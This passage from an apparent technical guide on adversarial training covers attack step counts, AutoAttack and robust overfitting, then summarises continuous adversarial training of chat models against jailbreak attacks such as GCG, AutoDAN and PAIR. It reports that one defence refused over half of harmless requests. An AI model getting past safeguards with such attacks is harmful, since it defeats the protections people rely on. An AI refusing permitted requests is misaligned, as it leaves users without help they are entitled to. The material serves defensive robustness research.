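These experiments are strong evidence that batch normalization causes the problem, but they don't explain why short attacks miss the damaging changes that long ones find. Using separate batch normalization layers for clean and attacked images has a practical drawback, since nobody knows at test time whether an image has been attacked. Clean accuracy was 64.4% with the layers for attacked images and about 79% with the layers for clean images, which is as high as with ordinary training.

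Mixed training did work in some settings. Xie and Yuille saw no such failure on ImageNet with a budget of 8 levels, and they cite earlier work in which mixed training was reliable on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. A recipe that passes these tests on CIFAR-10 therefore needs testing again on a larger dataset or with a larger budget.

### When each image fails

A single long attack can show how accuracy changes with the number of steps if the evaluation code records the step at which the model first misclassifies each image. On ordinary robust models, most failures come early. In the 1,000-step attacks that Doldo and colleagues ran, the images that fooled the model took a median of two or three steps to do so, and a mean of at most eight. If many failures come after step 20, that is therefore a reason to run the attack for longer. The ten-step mixed model on ImageNet, for instance, lost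 52 points of accuracy between steps 20 and 2,000.

Durgule compared failure times with the average loss on two small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison used a 20-step attack on 3,000 images for each network. The average losses at the end differed by only 0.05, but at a budget of 0.2, one network had 8.35% robust accuracy and the other had 68.24%. Failures on the less robust network were scattered over the attack, while many more images stayed correctly classified through all 20 steps on the other.

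Failure times are still worth recording, but this comparison is weak evidence that they provide information the loss doesn't. The recorded attacks used a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks had similar robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so we would expect their losses to be similar too.

### When accuracy levels off too high

Measured accuracy can level off well above its true value if the attack uses an unsuitable loss. Extra steps and restarts don't fix this, because they maximize the same loss.

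The usual cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the logits. If a model gives the correct class a logit of 10 and two other classes 8 and 4, the correct class has a probability of about 88%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would not change the predicted class, but the probability would round to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow.

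AutoAttack therefore adds a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let z_y be the logit of the correct class, and let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the largest and third-largest logits. The basic form is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

In the example, this is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −1/3, with or without the factor of 100. A positive value means the attack has succeeded.

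Croce and Hein chose the four parts of AutoAttack to fail in different ways:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, for 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs, with 5,000 queries.

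Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models from published defences. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points on 13 models and 30 points on eight. For the remaining model, from Qin and colleagues, the AutoAttack result was within 0.03 points of an evaluation that used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 and extra unlabelled images using MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. The network had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under their combination of stronger attacks. They called this an extreme case and described the masking that MART tends to produce as moderate.

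Even a moderate effect can reverse a comparison. *MemLoss* evaluated ResNet-18 models trained with MART and TRADES in three ways. The margin loss in the table compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes.

| Evaluation attack | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps, 5 runs | 51.72% | 52.71% |
| PGD with margin loss, 40 steps | 49.90% | 48.84% |
| AutoAttack | 48.84% | 47.22% |

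MART looks better under ordinary PGD and worse under the other two attacks. Changing the loss was enough to reverse the order, so it makes sense to try a second loss before running hundreds of restarts.

### Reading the parts of AutoAttack

The combined AutoAttack score doesn't show why a model lost accuracy, but the scores for each attack often do. The next table gives results from Croce and Hein for four models. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) trains with a different loss, and the k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

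| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss*, CIFAR-10 | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

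The first row shows the healthy pattern. The three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is much weaker because it doesn't use gradients.

In the third row, Auto-PGD fails with the cross-entropy loss but works with DLR, so the main problem is the loss. The fourth row shows severe gradient masking. FAB finds no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while a random search does better than every gradient attack.

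The MNIST model has a milder form of the same problem. Square Attack lowers its accuracy about 2 points further than either version of Auto-PGD does, to slightly below the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues measured with 20 runs of 100 steps. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. An evaluation on MNIST therefore needs a gradient-free attack even when the gradient-based attacks give similar results.

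Another way to avoid the model's own gradients is a transfer attack, which computes changes to images using one model and tests them on another. Mądry and colleagues attacked an independently trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD. The original network classified 64.2% of those images correctly, compared with 50.0% under a direct attack. A direct attack should be stronger, as it was here. If the transfer attack lowers accuracy more, the model's gradients are probably masked.

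### When AutoAttack is not enough

AutoAttack seems close to the best available evaluation for ordinary adversarially trained networks. RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for each model, which for these networks is at most about 0.1 points below the AutoAttack figure.

The gap can be much larger when someone adds an unusual component to a trained network. Three entries on RobustBench use this approach:

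| Base model | Base, AutoAttack | With added component, AutoAttack | With added component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| *Robust Principles* (2023) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component appeared to add 1 to 5 points, but under a stronger attack the model with the component scored below the base model. The first two use MeanSparse, which removes small variations from the network's internal values. The stronger attack replaced this operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The third adds a block based on differential equations, and its score fell further under input changes that were crafted against the base model.

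If a model contains a component that blocks or distorts gradients, such as rounding, random choices or a preprocessing step, the evaluation needs an attack designed for that component. For a plain network trained with PGD, the six tests are normally enough.

### Choosing the saved checkpoint

Robust accuracy on test images often peaks before training ends, so trainers usually save checkpoints at intervals and keep the one that scores best under a validation attack. If that attack is weak, this procedure favours checkpoints whose robustness it overestimates. A strong evaluation at the end can reveal the mistake, but by then the trainer may have deleted a better checkpoint.

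If the six ImageNet models in the earlier table were checkpoints, a ten-step validation attack would select the one with 56.6% accuracy, which drops to 3.2% under 2,000 steps. In one-step training, selecting by accuracy under a one-step attack is even worse, because that accuracy jumps when the model collapses.

Validating with an attack on the same loss used in training is also risky. Gowal and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model with an attack on the margin loss and another with an attack on cross-entropy. The margin-loss model had higher accuracy under a 40-step attack on the margin loss (54.72% against 53.87%) but lower accuracy under the stronger attacks (48.79% against 50.80%).

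Gowal and colleagues evaluated their own checkpoints with 40-step PGD on 1,024 images held out of both the training and test sets. They trained two models per setting, kept the one with higher robust accuracy on these images, and ran the full set of attacks only on that model. Running the validation attack after every epoch adds about 7% to the compute of ten-step training on CIFAR-10, while running it every fifth epoch adds about 1.5%. With 1,024 images, robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints may be noise.

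It is therefore safer to keep the best three to five checkpoints and run AutoAttack on each, still using validation images. *MemLoss* selected its checkpoints with 20-step PGD on the test images. This risks favouring models whose robustness PGD overestimates, and it biases the reported accuracy upwards because the same images are used to select the model and evaluate it.

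## Finding out why a stronger training attack does not help

If doubling the step count doesn't improve robust accuracy, the attack may already have been strong enough. A small difference in loss between short and long attacks often suggests this. In that case, the model can still be far from robust, but more steps don't address the cause of the remaining error.

### Dividing up the remaining error

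The trainer can tell the main causes apart by running the training attack and a much longer attack on the finished model, each on about 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. This gives four robust accuracies. The values below are invented.

| Attack | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack | 85% | 50% |
| Long attack | 83% | 48% |

Under the long attack, the model gets 52% of the test images wrong. That error is the sum of three parts:

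$$100 - 48 \;=\; (100 - 85) + (85 - 83) + (83 - 48) \;=\; 15 + 2 + 35$$

The model failed to fit 15% of its training images, even under the attack it trained with. The training attack missed damaging changes on a further 2%. The remaining 35 points are the difference between images the model trained on and images it didn't.

Extra attack steps directly affect only the 2 points. They may change the other two parts indirectly, sometimes for the worse, because stronger attacks make the training images harder to fit.

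### Robust overfitting

The gap between a model's performance under attack on training images and on test images can grow during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a ten-step attack, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss under attack on training images kept falling. Clean test accuracy did not reveal the decline, since it rose from 86.1% to 86.6%.

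Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. It appears even when the evaluation uses the same attack as training, and they found it on every dataset they tried. In the table, CIFAR-100 is a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet run continued training a published model.

| Data | Budget | Attack steps | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
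| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 5 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 10 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 1 | 70.8% | 68.4% | 2.4 |

The last two rows come closest to testing the effect of the step count. Using ten steps instead of one gained 0.8 points at the best checkpoint but did not reduce the decline. Two settings in one norm are weak evidence, but they fit the mechanism. The attack searches the boxes around the training images, and even an exact search would find only the highest loss in those boxes. A large network can lower that loss by learning peculiarities of the 50,000 training images. Searching the same boxes more thoroughly adds no information about the boxes around other images.

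More data does add such information. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on another 500,000 images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and its best robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%, although each epoch took twice the compute. Two common forms of data augmentation reduced the decline but raised the peak by no more than half a point. A network twice as wide peaked at 58.2% but still lost 7 points by the end of training.

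The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the checkpoint and got 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, only 0.2 points below the best checkpoint of the run. Early stopping also changes comparisons between methods. With it, ordinary PGD training reached 57.7% under a 20-step attack, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had also used an early checkpoint. Comparing step counts at the last epoch can be misleading too, because an 8-point decline by then can easily hide a half-point gain.

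### Images the model cannot fit

If robust accuracy is low even on training images, the model is failing at its training task. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) studies how this happens as the perturbation budget grows. Its example is a model with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^{θx}). Without an attack, training lowers the loss by making θ ever more negative.

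An attacker with budget ε can move the input anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative, so it jumps as θ passes zero. The slope of the worst loss jumps with it:

$$\text{slope just below } \theta = 0:\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{2}, \qquad \text{slope just above } \theta = 0:\; \frac{1+\epsilon}{2}$$

With ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so gradient descent still pushes θ below zero and the model learns. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, and the worst loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues proved that linear models with several classes behave the same way once the budget is large enough.

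The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had similar trouble. With large budgets, its gradients were small during the first 2,000 weight updates, so the weights hardly moved. The gradients were still large during the last 2,000 updates, so the weights kept changing instead of settling. When Liu and colleagues shifted the trained weights slightly in the direction of greatest curvature, the attack produced very different changes to the images, while a shift in a random direction left those changes almost the same. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* also reports that gradients are larger and more variable than in ordinary training, which slows the usual optimizer.

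These experiments vary the budget, not the step count. Lengthening the attack within the same box does not change the true worst-case loss. But if the attack's steps together cover too little distance, the model is in effect trained on a smaller box, so lengthening the attack can cause some of the same difficulties as increasing the budget.

Low robust accuracy on training images can mean that the network is too small or that the optimizer failed to find good weights. Two further runs help to distinguish these causes. One uses a wider network, and the other keeps the original network but raises the perturbation budget gradually from zero to its full value. If the second run fits the training images much better, the original network was large enough and the optimizer had failed to find good weights.

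Liu and colleagues tried this gradual increase. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it raised accuracy under Square Attack from 80.4% to 83.2%. With the ResNet-18 and a budget of 8 levels, it raised accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss from 42.7% to 44.3%. On VGG, an older type of network, the gain was mostly in clean accuracy, which rose by 4.7 points.

If the loss on a ten-class problem stays near 2.3, training has failed badly, and the model is probably giving all classes about equal probability whatever the image. Narrow networks are the most prone to this because all the ReLU units in a layer can become permanently inactive, which stops gradients from reaching earlier layers.

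### Steps taken after the model is already wrong

PGD keeps raising the loss after the model has misclassified an image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that these later steps can do harm because they push an image so far into another class's region that the model can fit it only by losing accuracy on clean images. In a small network trained on two classes, 20-step attacks left the internal representations of the two classes heavily mixed. Stopping each attack at the first misclassification mostly avoided this mixing.

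Their method, friendly adversarial training, adds a second number τ to the usual step limit K. Once the model misclassifies an image, the attack on that image takes at most τ more steps. With K = 10 and τ = 2, an image that the model first misclassifies after step 3 gets five steps in total, and one that it never misclassifies gets all ten. Setting τ = K gives ordinary PGD-K.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 with different values of τ, five times each. As τ increased, robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off above τ = 2, while clean accuracy kept falling. τ counts only the steps after a misclassification, and images that the network kept classifying correctly still received all K steps, so this result doesn't mean that two attack steps are enough.

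Clean accuracy improved on larger networks too. The last two columns of the table give robust accuracy at a budget of 8 levels, under PGD and under an attack on the margin loss.

| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| PGD, stopped early | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| PGD, stopped early | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
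| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| TRADES, stopped early | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |

At the same budget, stopping early gains about 2 points of clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy nearly unchanged. But the rows for PGD and TRADES without early stopping are published figures, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also didn't use AutoAttack, so they could have missed a half-point drop in robustness.

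It isn't clear that misclassification is what matters, because stopping early also makes the changes to the image smaller. In some of these experiments the attack started at the clean image and took ten steps of ε/10, so an image that stopped after five steps had moved by at most half the budget. Smaller changes usually mean higher clean accuracy, whatever makes them smaller. The third row of the table is consistent with this, since doubling the budget removed the gain in clean accuracy and increased robustness.

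Stopping the attack early may also help by making training easier. With ordinary PGD training of a ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell sharply once the training budget passed about 15 levels. With friendly training at τ = 3, this drop did not occur until about 23. The attacks in friendly training are short at first, because a new model is easy to fool, and lengthen as the model improves. This resembles gradually increasing the budget, which Liu and colleagues found helpful.

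To check whether wasted steps are the problem, the trainer can record the step at which the model first misclassifies each training image, then calculate the share of all attack steps that come after that point. For an image first misclassified at step 3, going from 10 steps to 20 raises the number of later steps from 7 to 17. If the share is large, and clean accuracy has fallen as K increased while accuracy under AutoAttack has not risen, one run with τ = 2 is a sensible next experiment. Stopping early saves compute only if the code drops finished images from the batch.

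### Updates that raise the worst loss

Even an attack that finds the exact worst point can lead to a bad weight update. Write f(θ) for the worst loss in the box, and S for the set of all the changes that reach it. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which f changes when the weights move in a direction d:

$$D_d f(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S}\; d^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

If S contains a single change, moving against the gradient at that change lowers the worst loss. If S contains several, the direction has to lower the loss at all of them, and moving against the gradient at one may not lower it at the others. Mądry and colleagues had drawn a corollary from the theorem that moving against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst loss, provided that gradient is nonzero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* refuted this corollary.

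Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives a very short version:

$$f(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in [-1,\,1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|$$

At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so an attack may return δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, and a gradient descent step with learning rate η moves θ to −η. The worst-case loss rises from 0 to η, however small η is.

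In this case θ = 0 was already the best weight, so no update could have helped. The earlier example with two tied points, A and B, is more troubling because a good update existed. The gradients at the two points have a negative inner product, so a step against one gradient raises the loss at the other point. The paper's remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), averages the gradients from several adversarial examples, with weights chosen to give the steepest shared descent. For A and B, equal weights give the good update.

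Exact ties must be rare in real networks, but near ties cause the same problem. The update based on A raised the loss at B by 0.3, so the worst loss still goes up if B's loss started less than 0.3 below A's. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starts tend to reach similar losses at distant points, and Cevher also shows this in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. A lower learning rate makes near ties less harmful, but extra attack steps don't, because they locate one maximum more precisely without finding the others.

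Approximate maxima cause a separate problem, which a better search does help with. Suppose the loss is θδ², with θ positive and δ between −1 and 1. An attack that starts at δ = 0 finds a zero gradient and stays there. The gradient with respect to θ is δ², also zero, so the weights don't change even though the worst-case loss is θ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that training can stall this way. Mądry and colleagues were more hopeful about local maxima, arguing that an update from any real adversarial example lowers the loss at that example, which is some progress even if a worse one exists.

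The theory has other gaps. Wang and colleagues, who introduced FOSC, point out that ReLU and max-pooling don't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, proves that training may never converge, even for a linear classifier, when the attacker and model take turns making their best response. A stronger attack couldn't fix this because the attacker's response is already optimal. The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary training, though, which takes small steps instead of full best responses.

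It is doubtful that any of this matters much in practice. DDi made early gains on some networks, but PGD still did better on the usual ones, and the paper does not explain why. Cevher, a co-author, says in the lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) had made much the same point about inexact maxima. One plausible reason is that each update averages over a whole batch, which dilutes a bad direction for any one image.

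A trainer who suspects this cause can test it on a few batches:

1. Run a long attack with several restarts and record the average worst loss.
2. Make one plain gradient update from the usual training attack, with momentum off and batch normalization fixed.
3. Run the long attack again from the same starts.
4. Restore the weights and repeat with a learning rate 10 and then 100 times lower.

If the worst loss rises only at the normal learning rate, the update is too large. If it also rises at the lowest rate, its direction is probably wrong.

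### Evidence that a better search still helps

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the problem is the attack's loss. Suppose that an attack on a four-class model can reach two points, where the model's probabilities are (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) and (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), and the first class is correct. Only the first point fools the model. But its cross-entropy loss is 0.71, compared with 1.35 at the second, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy perfectly will choose the second point and fail to fool the model.

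Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class to raise that class's logit relative to the correct class's, then keeps the most successful perturbation. They report that training with BETA removes robust overfitting, which they attribute to using the wrong loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim. Cevher's lecture gives results for CIFAR-10. The table adds the number of gradient passes per update, assuming nine searches per image.

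| Training attack | Gradient passes | Final clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, best checkpoint | Auto-PGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 83.21% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 46 | 86.67% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 91 | 85.30% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 181 | 81.72% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Going from five to 20 steps raises final robust accuracy by 4.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5 points, and the BETA models barely decline after their peak. This is good evidence that the search can matter. If the step size stayed the same, though, part of the gain may come from the attack moving farther.

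With ten steps each, the best BETA and PGD checkpoints are equally robust, so BETA mainly helps when training isn't stopped early. Twenty-step BETA scores 0.9 points higher than the best PGD checkpoint but needs about 16 times as many gradient passes. The size of the PGD model's decline is uncertain. It is 1.7 points under Auto-PGD but 6.8 under ten-step PGD, and the final model scores lower under ten-step PGD (39.90%) than under Auto-PGD, even though Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack.

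A better search should help most when a long attack fools the model on many more training images than the training attack does. This was probably true of the ImageNet models trained with logit pairing, since increasing the training attack from ten steps to 30 made them so much more robust. When both attacks fool the model on about the same training images, the other causes are worth checking first.

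### Symptoms and next changes

More than one row can apply to the same model. The first three need only the four measurements and the saved checkpoints.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| A long attack fools the model on many more training images than the training attack does | Weak search or gradient masking | Check the total travel, then add steps |
| Robust accuracy is high on training images and much lower on test images, often after an earlier peak | Robust overfitting | Keep the best validation checkpoint, then add data |
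| Robust accuracy is low on training images at the end of training | Network too small, or optimization failing | Raise the budget gradually, then try a wider network |
| Clean accuracy falls as K rises, robust accuracy stays flat, and most steps follow a misclassification | Changes larger than the model can usefully learn from | Stop each attack about two steps after the model's first error |
| The worst loss on a batch rises after an update, even with a tiny learning rate | Conflicting maxima | Try averaging gradients from several adversarial examples |

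## Setting the attack when training language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Tokens are discrete, so PGD can't change text in small steps. However, the model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can change continuously. Training attacks therefore alter the embeddings, or the activations that later layers compute from them. The attacks used to test the finished model usually still have to be real text.

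### Budget, step size and start

Most recipes measure the budget by the Euclidean length (ℓ2) of the change, not by its largest coordinate. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) caps the size of the change to the whole input, while later work on chat models caps the change to each token, often at a percentage of the average embedding length. A percentage is useful because embeddings have no common scale like the 0 to 255 of pixels, so a change of 0.05 can be large in one model and small in another.

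The right step size depends on how the attack uses the gradient. *FreeLB* divides the gradient by its length, so each step has length α and K steps travel a total of Kα, which can be compared directly with ε. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) keeps the sign step from image attacks, which has length α√d in an embedding of d numbers. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per embedding, so each step is 64α long.

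The pixel rule of α = ε/4 would therefore give steps 16 times as long as the budget. Projection would shrink each result back to the boundary and leave little except the latest gradient's direction, so earlier steps would hardly count. To keep the total travel at 2.5ε, the step size has to be

$$\alpha = \frac{2.5\,\epsilon}{K\sqrt{d}}$$

which is ε/256 for ten steps on Llama-2-7B. No experiment described here tests whether 2.5 is a good multiple for text.

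Starting points vary too. *FreeLB* starts from random noise. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to ignore instructions hidden in the data they process, adds ten extra embeddings and starts them as copies of common words such as "the" and "of". Restarts seem no more useful for text than for images. When Zhu and colleagues ran PGD from 100 random starts on a text model, with a budget of 1% of the input's length, the runs reached almost the same loss.

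### Few steps on text classifiers

Like free adversarial training, *FreeLB* uses each gradient pass for both the attack and the weights. But it averages the weight gradients over all K steps and updates the weights only once, at the end. Each update therefore takes K gradient passes, instead of the K + 1 needed for standard PGD training with K steps. The model trains on the starting point and on the result of every step except the last. With K = 2, it trains on the input with random noise added and on the result of a single attack step.

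Zhu and colleagues list their best settings for eight language-understanding tasks. All use two or three steps (K), with step sizes (α) from 0.025 to 0.15 and budgets (ε) from 0.15 to 0.6. On five tasks, Kα is smaller than ε. They note that the attack can still reach the boundary because of its random start, but this should be rare, because the starting noise is typically ε/√3, or 0.58ε, long and in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For the sentiment task, with ε = 0.6 and α = 0.1, the farthest point the model trains on is typically √(0.35² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.36 from the clean input.

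This weak attack suited the goal of improving accuracy on ordinary text. The overall score of BERT-base, a small language model, rose from 78.3 to 79.4, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only by how much the loss could rise near each input's embeddings, and did not test changes to the words.

They also found that when a model uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, it helps to switch off the same units at every attack step. If the units change between steps, each step increases the loss of a different network. Keeping them fixed raised the median score on a grammar task from 69.31 to 71.12.

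*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested such models against attacks that replace words with near-synonyms, such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The table shows how the norm limit affected the accuracy of BERT models that sort news articles by topic.

| Norm limit ε | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
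|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

A looser limit helped a great deal in three of the four comparisons and barely changed clean accuracy. The last two rows are identical because the steps couldn't reach a distance of 1. With 1,000 test texts, each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small changes in the last column could be due to chance.

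Li and colleagues then removed the limit and varied K. Robust accuracy peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and at ten for PGD, while clean accuracy peaked at five for both. But without a limit, the attack can reach a distance of Kα, so every extra step also enlarges the budget. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger search region. This is good evidence that the original budgets were too small for word substitution, but it doesn't show that more steps help within a fixed budget.

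### Recipes for chat models

For chat models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. An earlier method, R2D2, trained against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. Each GCG attack in R2D2's training takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with ten PGD steps on the embeddings, which take ten forward and ten backward passes. A weight update on one batch then took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568.

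*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) similarly reports that training the weights took less than 3% of the compute in its version of R2D2, a discrete training method.

In their text, Xhonneux and colleagues report sign steps of 0.0001 to 0.001 and budgets of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. For two models, their settings table gives 30% where the text gives 10%, so it is worth checking the code before copying the settings. If the step size is in the embedding's own units, ten steps of 0.0001 can move an embedding in a 7-billion-weight model by at most 0.064. That is enough to use a full 5% budget only if the average embedding length is below about 1.3.

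The next table gives some of their results. The AutoDAN and PAIR attacks rewrite the prompt in fluent language, and PAIR uses a second language model to do so.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, continuous attack | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
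| Mistral-7B, continuous attack | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

Training against the continuous attack made Zephyr far more robust but left Mistral almost as vulnerable to PAIR as before. R2D2 stopped the attack it trained on but was weaker against PAIR, and it refused more than half of the harmless requests.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, ran PGD on the activations at four evenly spaced layers as well as on the embeddings. The attack changes only the prompt positions, and each layer has its own ℓ2 limit. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate was 3.3%, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Training took nine times as many passes as refusal training, compared with 6,558 times as many for R2D2.

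Sheshadri and colleagues chose the perturbation budget by trying several values but don't state the step count K or step size α. A budget that works for one layer may not suit another. In experiments on removing dangerous knowledge, an attack on an earlier layer needed a smaller budget; otherwise the model failed to unlearn. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so it may be wrong to limit the perturbation equally in every direction. Rescaling the space to even out this variation weakened unlearning in one test but preserved more of the model's general ability.

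*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) applied the method of Xhonneux and colleagues to six models, with the same budget of ε = 0.05 for each. Training took less than 17 minutes per model. The table shows four of the models before and after training. The win rate is the share of ordinary answers that a judge model preferred to an older reference model's.

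| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |

The same nominal budget lowered Mistral's win rate by 75 points but Qwen's by only 14, so a budget that works for one model needs retuning for another. Xhonneux and colleagues' own budget sweep is a poor guide because they report in the main text that larger budgets made a model more robust and less useful, but describe the opposite in the appendix.

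Other recent work keeps a standard attack or varies something other than K:

- *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used ten steps on GPT-2 Small, and varied the budget between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length.
- *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to difficult examples and leaves the continuous attack unchanged.
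- *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) tunes the strength of its attack on activations and the number of dimensions it changes.

The following table compares the main recipes. Budgets and step sizes are in different units, so only the step counts are directly comparable.

| Recipe | What the attack changes | K | Step size | Budget | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
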